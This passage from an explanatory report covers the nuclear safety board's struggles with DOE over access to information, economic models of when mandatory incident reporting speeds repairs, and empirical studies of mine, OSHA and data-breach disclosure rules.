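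GAO's findings largely supported the Board. The order restricted access in ways the statute did not, and it broke with long-standing practice at Pantex, where Board staff had attended certain safety meetings. In December 2019, before GAO reported, Congress added the health and safety of employees and contractors to the Board's mission and clarified when the Secretary could refuse access. DOE replaced the order with Order 140.1A in June 2020.

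The new order solved only part of the problem. Board officials worried that DOE could still use its limited statutory right to withhold information to deny them material they had seen in the past. GAO recommended that the two agencies put a shared understanding of that right in writing, and the agencies signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022. DOE rejected GAO's separate advice to train its staff more thoroughly on the order.

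The agreement did not settle the matter for long. In January 2026, DNFSB (2026) told Congress that DOE had not formally refused any information in the previous six months but had been slow to respond. Over the next six months the Board counted eight explicit refusals, and in July it called its access problems the most significant in its history. Several of the refusals followed a March 10 memorandum in which, according to the Board, senior DOE officials claimed that the Secretary could deny access to matters outside the Board's jurisdiction.

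The text of the statute favours the Board on access, because the Secretary must provide what "the Board considers necessary". DOE has a better argument about which subjects the Board may review. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, paused its support for a review of electrical testers used on nuclear explosives at Pantex while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction. The exclusion of weapons safety from that jurisdiction gives NNSA some grounds for raising the question. The Board replied that the plant's safety case relies on the testers, since a stray electrical current could be dangerous in a nuclear explosive.

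The restrictions may matter most in Nevada, where the Board has no resident inspectors and relies on reports, schedules and databases to follow what happens there. In early 2026, NNSA cut off access to several of these and later restored some with passages blacked out. The dispute was still unresolved in November, when Neugeboren (2026) reported on it in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*.

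Information can also arrive too late to be useful. Board staff asked DOE for a list, by December 18, 2025, of regulations it was thinking of letting expire. DOE did not send one, and in May 2026 it issued a rule adding expiry provisions to several regulations, so the Board lost its chance to comment before the decision.

DOE may also be gathering less information itself. In August 2026 it revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four others. In a letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate, and expressed concern that the changes would eliminate standardised reporting of incidents and injuries. If they do, the Board will have fewer leads on which to base a demand for a report.

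### An overseer with one member

Some of the Board's weaknesses were internal rather than caused by DOE. In 2018, reviews by the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA) and the Board's inspector general blamed many of its problems on a divisive and dysfunctional relationship among its members. Morale was low, and outsiders questioned whether the agency could do its job. GAO reported that staff satisfaction later recovered from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 in 2024.

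The Board has responded fairly well to advice about its own management. GAO counted 41 recommendations from itself, the inspector general and NAPA, and judged that the Board had fully addressed 36. These included all 26 from GAO and the inspector general, who follow up on their recommendations, though the inspector general had not yet formally closed four. They included only ten of the 15 from NAPA, which doesn't follow up. This fits the NTSB's claim that persistence helps, but NAPA had also asked for things the Board could not do alone, such as filling its empty seats.

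By the end of 2024, almost 60 percent of the agency's roughly 150 internal directives were overdue for review, because staff tended to put urgent safety work first. NRC OIG's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) puts organisational health and resource management at the top of its list for fiscal 2026.

The shortage of members is more serious. The Board has not had all five members since 2017, and it needs three for a quorum. It lacked a quorum from October 2023 to July 2024 and again from January 2025. The law allows the chair to exercise most of the Board's powers for up to a year without a quorum, but the chair needs another member's agreement to issue a recommendation. The Board issued the Los Alamos recommendation this way in January 2024, when it had only two members.

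That option disappeared when the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, finished his term on October 18, 2025 (DNFSB, 2025). His departure left Patricia Lee as the only member, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025). Without a second member to agree, she could not issue a recommendation even before the year's allowance ran out in January 2026.

Lee went on demanding reports, and some DOE officials argued that the department did not have to answer because the Board had no quorum. Months earlier, DOE officials had told GAO that the Board's status did not affect their day-to-day dealings with it. Lee replied in her April letter that the Secretary's duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. Her case is strongest for demands the Board made while it had a quorum, such as its January 2022 order for annual reports on preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions. DOE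 missed the January 2026 deadline for one of those reports. Her case is weaker for new demands she made alone after the allowance had expired.

The Board did have some political support. It had about 110 staff in mid-2025, and both the White House and the House of Representatives sought a larger budget for it in fiscal 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog's future*. Summers said he saw strong signs that the administration backed the agency.

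The Board could also still publish its findings. On October 28, 2026, radioactive residue caught fire inside a sealed work box at a Savannah River laboratory and burned for 45 minutes. La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab* describes the Board's one-page report, which revealed that the extinguisher had not put out the fire and that security had delayed some first responders because their badges lacked the right markings. Workers had been handling far larger quantities of the material than before. NNSA responded that it was reviewing its emergency plans.

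## Why might a duty to report speed up a fix, and why might it not?

The Department of Energy could leave the defence nuclear board's demands unanswered for months partly because the law sets no penalty for a missing report. A private company that hides a reportable incident usually risks a penalty, and economists have worked out how large that risk must be before a self-interested company will report itself. But reporting a problem does not fix it, and some measures that increase reporting can slow repairs.

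### When reporting pays

A company that has spilled a chemical can report the spill and bear the consequences, such as a fine, paperwork and lost customers. Or it can keep quiet and hope nobody notices. Call the total cost of reporting C, the chance that the authority discovers the spill anyway p, and the penalty for having stayed silent S. Silence costs the company p × S on average, so a company that cares only about money reports when

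C < p × S

If a company that hides an incident has a 10 percent chance of being caught and the penalty is $1 million, hiding it costs $100,000 on average, so reporting is worthwhile only if it costs the company less than that. Doubling either the chance or the penalty raises this threshold to $200,000. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If it owns only $300,000 in assets, a 10 percent chance of a $1 million penalty costs it $30,000 on average, and it will hide any incident that would cost more than that to report.

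This condition comes from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In their model, people who cause harm can either admit it and pay a sum for certain, or stay silent and risk paying a larger one. The main benefit is cheaper enforcement, because inspectors needn't look for people who have already come forward. Arun Malik independently analysed self-reporting of pollution in 1993. Neither work was written to explain faster repairs, and Kaplow and Shavell mention speed only in a footnote, which says that early word of a toxic spill may help limit the damage.

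The condition also shows how large a discount an authority must give companies that report. Suppose the fine for the spill is $1 million whether or not the company reports it. The company will never report, since silence gives it a 90 percent chance of paying nothing. Halving the fine for companies that report doesn't help, because $500,000 is still five times the $100,000 that silence costs on average. The authority has to take off at least $900,000. If the chance of discovery were 60 percent, halving the fine would be enough. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small for this reason.

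An authority can also be too lenient. A fine of $100,000 for a reported spill keeps the company's average cost per spill the same as before, so the company has just as much reason to prevent one. If the fine is only $10,000, the company will report more readily but take less care.

Kaplow and Shavell argue that criminals who confess should get a large discount on their punishment when the police have little evidence, as they do immediately after a crime, and a small one once the police have gathered a lot. A safety regulator could likewise reward prompt reporting by offering its most lenient terms in the first few days and making them less lenient as its own inspectors gather evidence.

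### Expensive repairs

Reporting a fault often commits the company to repairing it, and the cost of the repair can outweigh the risk of a fine. Suppose the repair costs $500,000 and the company would not otherwise make it. If it reports the fault, it pays the $500,000. If it doesn't, it has a 10 percent chance of paying for both the repair and a $1 million penalty, which costs $150,000 on average, so it stays silent. The penalty would have to exceed $4.5 million, nine times the cost of the repair, to make reporting the less expensive choice. If the chance of discovery were 50 percent, a penalty just above the cost of the repair would be enough.

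When inspection is weak, companies with a duty to report will tend to report the faults that are cheap to fix. Raising the chance of discovery does more to get expensive faults reported than raising the penalty by the same proportion, because a company that is caught has to pay for the repair as well as the penalty.

There is good theoretical reason to expect more repairs when companies do report. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, extended the model to harm that can still be cleaned up. In the extended model, companies that report always clean up when the benefits justify the cost, while silent companies do so only if the authority catches them. If ten spills are worth cleaning up and each has a 10 percent chance of discovery, companies clean up one on average if they hide them and all ten if they report them. Clean-up can also start as soon as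 the report arrives, rather than waiting for an inspector to visit.

Innes's result assumes an authority that can penalise companies, which an advisory board cannot do.

### The incentive not to look

Many faults stay hidden until someone looks for them, and a duty to report known faults can discourage companies from looking. In the early 1990s, the Coors Brewing Company paid for an environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. The company disclosed the finding, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would not have discovered on its own. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) use the case in *Environmental Self-Auditing* to explain why companies avoid inspecting themselves.

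An investigation leaves documents and witnesses behind, so the authority is more likely to discover any fault the company doesn't fix. In one of Pfaff and Sanchirico's examples, the chance of detection is 30 percent for a company that has investigated and 15 percent for one that hasn't. With a $1 million fine in both cases, investigating and leaving the fault alone doubles the average fine from $150,000 to $300,000. They propose fining companies more if they never investigated. A $2 million fine for those companies would make the average $300,000 whether or not they investigated. But regulators can rarely tell how hard a company has looked.

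Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, make a similar objection to compulsory disclosure itself. In a simplified version of their argument, a manufacturer is deciding whether to spend $50,000 on a safety test. A good result, which has a 50 percent chance, would add $200,000 to profits once customers heard about it. A bad result would cost $180,000 if it became public. If disclosure is voluntary, the manufacturer can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, so the test is worth $100,000 on average and the manufacturer runs it. If disclosure is compulsory, the test is worth only $10,000 on average, so the manufacturer doesn't run it and customers learn nothing.

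In this model, a manufacturer can conceal bad results because customers can't tell whether it is hiding something or never ran a test. Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better, and they could not find a simple way to tell which will be. Their model also concerns what customers buy, not how quickly engineers fix faults. Its lesson for incident reporting applies mostly to hidden defects and to near misses that only careful monitoring would reveal, because people notice an accident such as a plant explosion without doing any research.

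The objection is also weaker if companies must compensate everyone they harm, whether or not they were careless. Customers who expect full compensation don't care how risky the product is, so a company loses no sales by publishing a bad result. But full compensation is hard to achieve, especially for accidents that kill people or cost more than the company is worth.

### Making companies look

The government could require testing or monitoring as well as reporting, so that a company cannot protect itself by staying ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell accept in principle that if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, it should also make them disclose what they find.

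A regulator can only require the tests it thinks of. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of US rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the cables last. Mattress makers have to expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to test whether the smoke is poisonous. Such minimum tests work best for known dangers. For a new technology, the regulator may know less than the company about which tests would reveal something worrying.

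The tester may also have reasons to please the company. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on environmental audits of industrial plants in India. Some plants chose and paid their own auditors, as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. They concluded that letting plants choose and pay their auditors can corrupt the information and undermine regulation. A monitoring duty therefore needs rules on who chooses and pays the monitor.

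Regulators can also use leniency to encourage companies to look for violations. Under a 1995 policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it within 10 days and corrects it within 60. The company must also prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. Unlike a duty to report alone, this policy rewards companies for fixing a violation as well as disclosing it.

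Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations disclosed under the EPA's self-audit policy with those the agency had found through ordinary enforcement. They concluded that the typical self-audited violation was relatively minor and more likely to concern reporting requirements. Four years earlier, they had warned that companies might confess to small violations to distract the agency from large ones. But the policy excludes violations that have caused or may cause serious harm, which explains some of this pattern.

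### Four routes from report to repair

A duty to report a fault can lead to a repair by creating a deadline inside the company, bringing pressure from the regulator, warning other companies, or making the fault public. Each of these can fail for different reasons.

An internal deadline can speed up a repair before anyone outside the company has read the report. Someone has to describe the incident by a set date, and the manager who signs the account may prefer to add that the company has already fixed the problem. This works if the delay came from inattention or from engineers who could not get managers to listen. The person who signs also needs the authority and money to order the repair, and the form should ask about causes and remedies as well as the event. If managers already know about the fault and have decided that the repair costs too much, the deadline speeds up only the report.

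A regulator can push for a fix only if its staff read the report in time, understand it well enough to recognise a poor fix, and can impose consequences if the company refuses. An overseer without enforcement powers lacks that leverage unless a stronger body takes up its advice. Staff who know less about the technology than the company does may accept a bad fix, or delay a good one by asking questions.

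Warnings matter most when many companies use the same equipment, as with the nine other plants that have the leaking valve. A warning helps them only if the report identifies the part and the cause precisely and the authority passes the warning on quickly, which secrecy rules can prevent. The other plants must also have spare parts and a reason to act. They have an advantage over the plant that reported because nobody is blaming them yet. However, the reporting company gains little from their repairs and may not want to help competitors, so someone has to pay it or compel it to share what it knows.

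Publicity works only if readers can understand the report and do something the company cares about, such as buying from a competitor, raising its insurance premium or voting to change the law. It works poorly on companies whose customers can't switch to a competitor. Customers who expect full compensation may not react either.

Publicity also affects whether a company reports at all. Suppose a report costs $30,000 in paperwork and, if published, another $80,000 in bad press. If hiding the incident carries a 10 percent chance of a $1 million penalty, the expected cost of hiding it is $100,000. The company would then file a confidential report for $30,000 but not a public one for $110,000. Publishing reports can therefore speed up repairs of the faults that companies disclose while reducing how many they disclose. An authority can prevent some of this drop in reporting by publishing the cause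 and the remedy without the company's name, but this removes most of the pressure from customers.

### When nobody has time to read the reports

More reports help a regulator only if it can deal with them. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, self-reporting saves money only if the inspections it avoids cost more than handling the extra reports and payments. If the chance of inspection is 10 percent, each inspection has to cost more than nine times as much as processing a report and collecting the fine. That is plausible for a chemical plant but less so for a minor traffic offence.

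Delay is the larger danger to safety. Suppose an authority receives 5,000 reports at once, 100 of them urgent, and staff read 20 each working day in no particular order. Reading them all takes 250 working days, so an urgent report waits about 125 working days, or 25 weeks, on average. If the leaking valve's report arrived on day 4 and waited that long, an official would read it around day 179, after the plant had finished the repair without help.

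Sorting by severity nearly eliminates the wait for urgent reports. If staff could identify the 100 urgent reports immediately, they would read them all in five days, with an average wait of two and a half days. The other 4,900 would wait, on average, only two and a half days longer than before. Sorting would save more time for urgent reports than any change in the reporting deadline could, and the authority would not need to hire anyone.

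Real sorting is slower and makes mistakes. Suppose it takes no time but misses 20 of the urgent reports and wrongly marks 5 percent of the others as urgent. Staff have 325 marked reports to read first, which takes just over 16 days. The 80 urgent reports among them wait about eight days on average, but the 20 missed ones wait about 133. The average for all urgent reports is 33 days, still far better than 125. Most of that 33-day average comes from the missed reports.

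| How staff read the 5,000 reports | Average wait for an urgent report (working days) |
|---|---|
| In no particular order | 125 |
| Urgent first, with perfect sorting | 2.5 |
| Urgent first, with the sorting errors above | 33 |

Sorting reports doesn't fix a lack of capacity. At 20 reports a day, the same staff can just keep up with 5,000 a year. Each year that 5,500 arrive, the backlog grows by 500 reports, or 25 days' work.

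### Why large penalties can make the pile worse

A large penalty for failing to report encourages companies to report not only serious faults but also events that may not be reportable. If filing a report costs $500 and failing to file one can bring a $1 million penalty, a company saves money on average by reporting any event with more than a 1-in-2,000 chance of bringing that penalty if left unreported. With a $10 million penalty, the cut-off falls to 1 in 20,000.

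Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, studied how fines affect reporting by US banks, which must report transactions they consider suspicious. A bank risks a fine for missing a case of money laundering but not for reporting an innocent customer. In his model, a moderate fine makes banks pay attention and report the right cases. If the fine exceeds a certain level, they report every transaction, and investigators learn nothing from the fact that a bank has filed a report. Prosecutions therefore rise with the fine at first and then fall.

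American figures fit this account. The federal agency that collects the reports imposed $0.1 million in fines in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. These national trends are weak evidence on their own, because investigators' priorities also changed after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

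However, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after on-site inspections. Inspections increased reporting, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This may be because inspectors can criticise a bank for careless reports as well as missing ones, whereas the fines in Takáts's model punish only failures to report.

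Takáts recommends lower fines, fine-free periods for banks with good records, and even a fee for each report. Kaplow and Shavell want to make reporting cheaper relative to silence. These recommendations conflict less than they appear to, because Kaplow and Shavell assume that people know whether they have caused harm, while Takáts assumes that banks are never sure. Heavy penalties suit events that everyone can recognise, such as a reactor shutdown, but are riskier when the law requires reports of anything "suspicious" or "potentially serious". However, people can evade a precise threshold. US banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, so money launderers split large deposits into smaller ones.

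### Predictions that evidence could test

The number of reports is a poor test of any of this. A rise could mean more accidents, more honesty or more defensive paperwork. A good test would compare the date of each fault with the dates of its discovery, report and repair, ideally before and after a reporting duty began and alongside similar companies that had no such duty. If the reasoning above is right, such data should show several patterns:

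- More frequent inspections should bring in reports of expensive faults as well as cheap ones. A duty with little inspection behind it should bring in mainly cheap ones.
- Repairs should speed up more where the authority can order them than where it can only advise, even if companies report equally fast in both places.
- After a duty to disclose begins, companies should do less voluntary testing for hidden defects unless the law also requires tests. Reports of obvious accidents shouldn't fall.
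- Other companies with the same equipment should make repairs sooner after a warning than they did before the authority began sharing reports.
- Publishing reports under companies' names should shorten repairs of the faults they disclose but reduce the share of faults they disclose, especially where inspections are rare.
- If penalties rise and the authority's staff doesn't grow, reports should increase while urgent ones wait longer. Better sorting should shorten that wait even if the total number of reports stays the same.

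## Has mandatory reporting made hazardous industries safer or quicker to correct faults?

The studies that come closest to measuring cause and effect suggest that disclosure duties have made some industries modestly safer. They can't show whether companies repaired faults sooner, because they count injuries, violations and thefts, not how long each fault lasted. The two best-designed studies also concern publicity more than reporting, because inspectors had already found the violations and only the number of other people who heard about them changed.

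### Mine safety records in company accounts

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial reform, that applies to mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator. These companies must list serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their quarterly and annual financial reports. If an inspector issues an imminent danger order, they must disclose it within four business days.

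The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which inspects mines and can close them, had been publishing all of this information on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But few people visited the site, which ranked about 54,500th among US websites in 2015, and outsiders could not easily tell who owned a mine. Berkshire Hathaway, for example, owned several through a chain of two other companies.

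*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to publish these records with 23,533 mines whose owners did not. It used data from 2002 to 2013 to measure how each group changed after the law took effect. The change in the second group shows what would probably have happened without the law. For example, if injuries fell from 100 to 70 a year in the first group and from 100 to 80 in the second, the estimated effect of the law would be the difference between 80 and 70, a fall of 12.5 percent.

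The actual results were close to that. Relative to the other mines, those under the new rule saw citations per hour of inspection fall by 11 percent and injuries per hour worked fall by 13 percent. The standard errors imply 95 percent ranges of about 5 to 16 percent for citations and 2 to 21 percent for injuries, so the true effect on injuries could be very small or fairly large. The researchers counted only injuries that killed or permanently disabled a worker or kept them off work for at least a week. There was about one fewer such injury a year for every 500 full-time workers.

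The improvement came with a fall of about 7 percent in coal output per hour worked, which the researchers estimated would raise labour costs by 0.9 percent of revenue. The published version of the study, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017), also found fewer citations and injuries and lower productivity.

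The main alternative explanation for this result is that companies with public shareholders may have reacted more strongly than private owners to the outcry over the Upper Big Branch disaster, which led to the law, and would have become safer without it. To test this, the researchers looked at the 2006 Sago Mine disaster, which also led to a new safety law, but one that applied to every mine. The two groups responded alike that time. When the researchers compared only mines of similar size and type, the effect on citations shrank by about a quarter and the effect on injuries barely changed.

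Inspectors might also have become more lenient once companies had to report serious citations in their accounts. If inspectors had relabelled serious violations as minor ones, minor citations should have risen. They fell too, though by less than serious ones, so some leniency remains possible. Leniency is harder to accept as an explanation for the fall in injuries, because the number of injuries does not depend on how inspectors classify violations.

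It is less clear why republishing information that was already public changed anything. Investors may have reacted to the disclosures. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41 percent, relative to the market, in the two days after a company disclosed an imminent danger order, and by about 2 percent after a company's first such disclosure. Before the law, when these orders appeared only on the regulator's website, prices hardly moved. But these averages come from 187 filings and are only weakly significant. Senior executives, who have to certify the accounts, also now had to sign off on their safety records every quarter, and that internal deadline may have prompted repairs.

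### Press releases about other people's violations

A second study isolates the effect of publicity even better. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most American workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers that broke its rules. According to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*, the agency required a release for any fine of at least $40,000 and sent it to local media and trade publications. An employer fined $41,000 had probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but normally only the first would appear in the news.

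Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff and found that publicising one facility's violations led other workplaces to comply much better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. JLC's *Study: OSHA Violation Press Releases Increase Compliance* puts the improvement at other facilities at 73 percent.

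The weak point is that OSHA sees violations only at workplaces it inspects. If a press release also changes which workplaces get inspected, those visited afterwards may differ from those visited before. For example, if the release frightens careless employers' workers into complaining, and the complaints bring inspectors, the inspectors would find more violations even if most employers had improved. Johnson sets out this problem formally in an appendix. The cutoff deals with differences between the employers that OSHA fined, but not with changes in which workplaces it inspects.

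Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved to avoid costly responses from their workers. If so, publicity would be less effective where workers have little bargaining power or never hear the news. An American Economic Association feature on the study suggests that the decline of unions and local newspapers might make press releases less effective.

Together, the two studies give good reason to think that publicity can improve safety. But they may overstate how much it would help if a government published the reports that companies file about themselves. Publicity can discourage companies from reporting their own faults, and neither study could detect this effect because inspectors had found the violations.

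### The 2015 severe injury rule

Since January 1, 2015, OSHA has also required employers to report any work-related injury that leads to hospitalisation, amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. Before then, employers had to report only deaths and accidents that hospitalised three or more people. They must still report deaths within eight hours. Unlike the NTSB, OSHA can inspect the workplace and penalise the employer after receiving a report.

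*Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (Michaels, 2016) reports that employers notified the agency of 10,388 severe injuries in the program's first year. In 62 percent of cases, OSHA asked the employer to investigate the accident and propose a remedy instead of sending an inspector. It inspected the workplace in about a third of cases, including 58 percent of those that involved amputations. Michaels, who ran OSHA at the time, argued that having employers investigate fixed hazards extremely well and took far less staff time.

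Some of his examples show quick corrections. After a machine at a tuna cannery in American Samoa amputated a worker's finger, OSHA staff spoke to the employer by phone the same day. By the following week, the cannery had sent a detailed report and installed a better guard. In Idaho, a valve cover severed the fingertip of a driver who was loading creamer into a tanker. Drivers had long known the valve was a problem. After the accident, the employer devised a tool for closing the valve without hands and warned the manufacturer and other likely users.

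The reports also let OSHA see a pattern that no single employer could have seen. Its Atlanta office noticed that many supermarket and restaurant workers were losing fingertips to food slicers, and it sent safety advice to more than 3,000 locations. Mandatory reporting is supposed to spread warnings in this way, but Michaels gave no figures on how many kitchens changed their practices or whether injuries fell.

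Michaels was confident that the new rule had prevented many thousands of injuries. His evaluation can't establish that, because it has no comparison group and relies on about a dozen of more than 10,000 cases. Managers who have just seen a machine sever a worker's finger have good reason to fit a guard even if they don't have to report the injury to OSHA. Michaels was also assessing his own agency's programme.

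*OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, 2018) examined a random sample of 100 reported severe injuries. OSHA had inspected 37 of the workplaces and left the other 63 employers to investigate the injuries themselves. All 63 described corrective actions they planned to take, but for 37 of those 63 (59 percent), OSHA had no evidence that they had taken them.

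In one case, a scale slid off a platform while a worker was lifting it with an overhead crane, and broke both his ankles. The employer promised to add supports to stop loads from shifting, and to train its painters and operators. OSHA closed the case a day after receiving the plan, without checking whether the employer had done either.

The 59 percent of hazards without evidence of repair may include some that were fixed, because the auditors were checking OSHA's files and some employers may have made repairs without sending photographs or receipts. But OSHA could not have known which employers had done so. Under its guidance, local offices were supposed to inspect a random selection of these workplaces afterwards, but the auditors found that OSHA had not inspected any.

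The auditors also estimated that in 87 percent of employer investigations (95 percent range about 79 to 95 percent), OSHA had not recorded why it left the investigation to the employer, had closed the case without enough evidence of a repair, or both. Much of this was poor record-keeping, since the missing explanations alone affected 50 of the 63 sampled cases. More seriously, the auditors found that OSHA had left 906 cases to employers when its own rules required an inspection, nearly all of them under a programme to prevent amputations.

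OSHA responded that the law requires employers only to report an injury, not to investigate it or prove that they have removed the hazard. On that reading, the employer's duty ends at the third of the seven steps from event to correction, and the last four depend on OSHA's follow-up or the employer's goodwill.

Michaels believed that perhaps half or more of severe injuries went unreported. He thought that many smaller employers did not know about the rule and that others chose not to report because not reporting seemed cheap. Until March 2016, the standard penalty for not reporting a severe injury was only $1,000. OSHA then raised it to $5,000, or up to $7,000 where a local director thought it necessary. Even that might not persuade an employer that expected a report to lead to an expensive inspection.

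OSHA didn't always penalise employers for reporting late. The auditors examined 21 deaths and severe injuries that employers had reported between two and 47 days after the event, and concluded that OSHA should have penalised the employer in 17 of these cases. OSHA told them it could do little more to find unreported injuries without a change in the law on sharing information or substantial extra resources.

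### Data breach notification

Of these cases, data breach laws are the closest to software, because the fault is often a weakness in a computer system, which only the company can examine and repair. Between 2003 and 2018, every US state passed a law requiring organisations to notify people when their personal information is lost or stolen. Some states also require them to notify a state regulator.

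The laws could reduce identity theft in two ways. People who receive a notice can protect themselves, for example by asking credit agencies to block new accounts in their name. Companies may also improve their security to avoid the expense and embarrassment of sending notices. Only the second corrects the fault, because blocking new accounts may make stolen data less useful to thieves but doesn't fix the company's security.

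In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) tried to measure the combined effect. They used identity theft victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. States passed disclosure laws at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in complaints after a state passed its law with the change in states that did not yet have one.

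*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) reports that Romanosky and colleagues' final estimate was a fall in identity theft of about 6.1 percent. A manuscript version of their study gave 5.7 percent, and an earlier draft, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2008), found no statistically significant effect. The 2008 draft could not have included the last years of data, so the result may depend on the period studied. The change between drafts is also a reason to treat the exact percentage with caution.

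Identity theft is a rough measure of these laws' effect because thieves also steal mail and search through rubbish, which no breach law can prevent. In one survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, 12 percent of identity thefts came from dealings with companies, while 56 percent of victims did not know the cause. Another survey attributed 35 percent to information that businesses controlled. The smaller the true share of thefts that involve company data, the harder it is to detect any effect of the laws.

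Comparing states could also understate the laws' benefit, because a company must follow the law of the state where each customer lives, wherever the company is based. If a retailer in Oregon improves its security because of California's law, it also protects customers in states that have no law. Identity theft would then fall both in states with a law and in states without one.

Kesari returned to the question with two decades of FTC data and a different method. For each state that adopted a provision, he constructed a "synthetic" version of the state, a weighted mix of other states whose complaint rates had followed a similar path beforehand. The gap that opened after adoption is the estimated effect. He also separated the laws into their parts, which earlier studies had mostly treated as one:

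| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Notify affected people (the basic duty) | Down 3–5% |
| Let victims sue | Down 3–5% |
| Notify a state regulator | Down about 10% |
| Cover encrypted data | Down about 10% |
| Report even breaches that the company considers low-risk | Up about 5% |

The result for regulators is the most relevant evidence in these studies on whether reporting to an authority as well as to the public helps. Kesari argues that regulators matter because they investigate breaches and recover money for victims. This would fit the prediction that reports do more good when they reach someone who can act on them. But a state that starts requiring reports to its regulator may also be tightening enforcement in other ways. Matching states on past complaints would not remove the effect of a new and more energetic attorney general.

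The increase from low-risk breaches is harder to interpret. People who receive too many notices may start to ignore them, including the important ones. Or the notices may prompt more people to check their accounts and complain to the FTC. Suppose a state has 1,000 identity thefts and one victim in ten complains, producing 100 complaints. If a new law cuts thefts to 900 but its notices lead 12 percent of victims to complain, the FTC receives 108 complaints. Reported identity theft would rise 8 percent even though actual theft fell 10 percent. The same effect would make the basic duty look less useful than it is.

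According to Kesari, *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016), a study in the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's journal, found some provisions of these laws associated with less identity theft and others with more. The study also points out that organisations with weak security may not notice a breach. A notification law has no direct effect on organisations that don't notice their breaches, and these may be the ones with the most to fix.

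### When more reports mean better reporting

The number of reported incidents often rises soon after a reporting law passes. This can happen even as an industry becomes safer, because the number depends on both how many incidents occur and what share of them people report.

Injury reports can rise while injuries fall if employers start reporting a larger share of them. According to the Department of Labor OIG, Massachusetts's public health department used workers' compensation claims to identify 120 of the most serious amputations and found that employers had reported only 38 of them, or 32 percent, to OSHA. If employers had doubled the share they reported while the number of amputations fell from 120 to 100, OSHA would have received about 63 reports, two-thirds more than before.

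Recorded data breaches increased after states passed disclosure laws, but many earlier breaches had never entered the statistics because companies did not have to disclose them. Romanosky and colleagues therefore studied identity theft reported by victims instead of breaches reported by companies. Breach notices may still affect how many victims complain, but this measure depends less on the companies subject to the law.

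A change in the reporting threshold has the same effect on the count. OSHA's 10,388 reports in 2015 can't be compared with earlier totals, because until then employers didn't have to report an incident that hospitalized two workers. The 2015 figure mainly shows how many incidents had not been reported to OSHA before. Later totals are also hard to compare with it while employers are still learning about the rule.

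Reported injuries can also fall because workers are discouraged from reporting them, even if the workplace is no safer. Some employers used to give workers prizes for not reporting injuries. Michaels says they switched to rewarding workers for removing hazards after talking to OSHA. An OSHA review between 2009 and 2012 found record-keeping violations at close to half of the workplaces it inspected. Workers told the reviewers that injuries were missing from the records mainly because of fear of reprisals and company disciplinary programmes.

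The best check on injury reports is a second record kept for another purpose, such as workers' compensation claims. Injured workers file these claims to get money, so the claims can reveal injuries that employers preferred not to report. When the inspector general surveyed the states that run their own workplace safety programmes, nine replied, and three of those used compensation data to look for missing reports. One estimated that employers were leaving out less than a quarter of injuries, and another estimated about half. Because these estimates differ so much, officials can learn little about one state from another state's count.

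Researchers can also focus on events that are hard to hide. For this reason, Christensen and colleagues left out minor mining injuries, which workers sometimes don't report to protect a safety bonus. Mine operators who hide a serious injury can face prison. If reports of minor injuries multiply while deaths and serious injuries stay level, better reporting is a likelier explanation than greater danger. Near misses are the hardest to interpret because they leave no compensation claim or hospital record to check the reports against.

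### The studies compared

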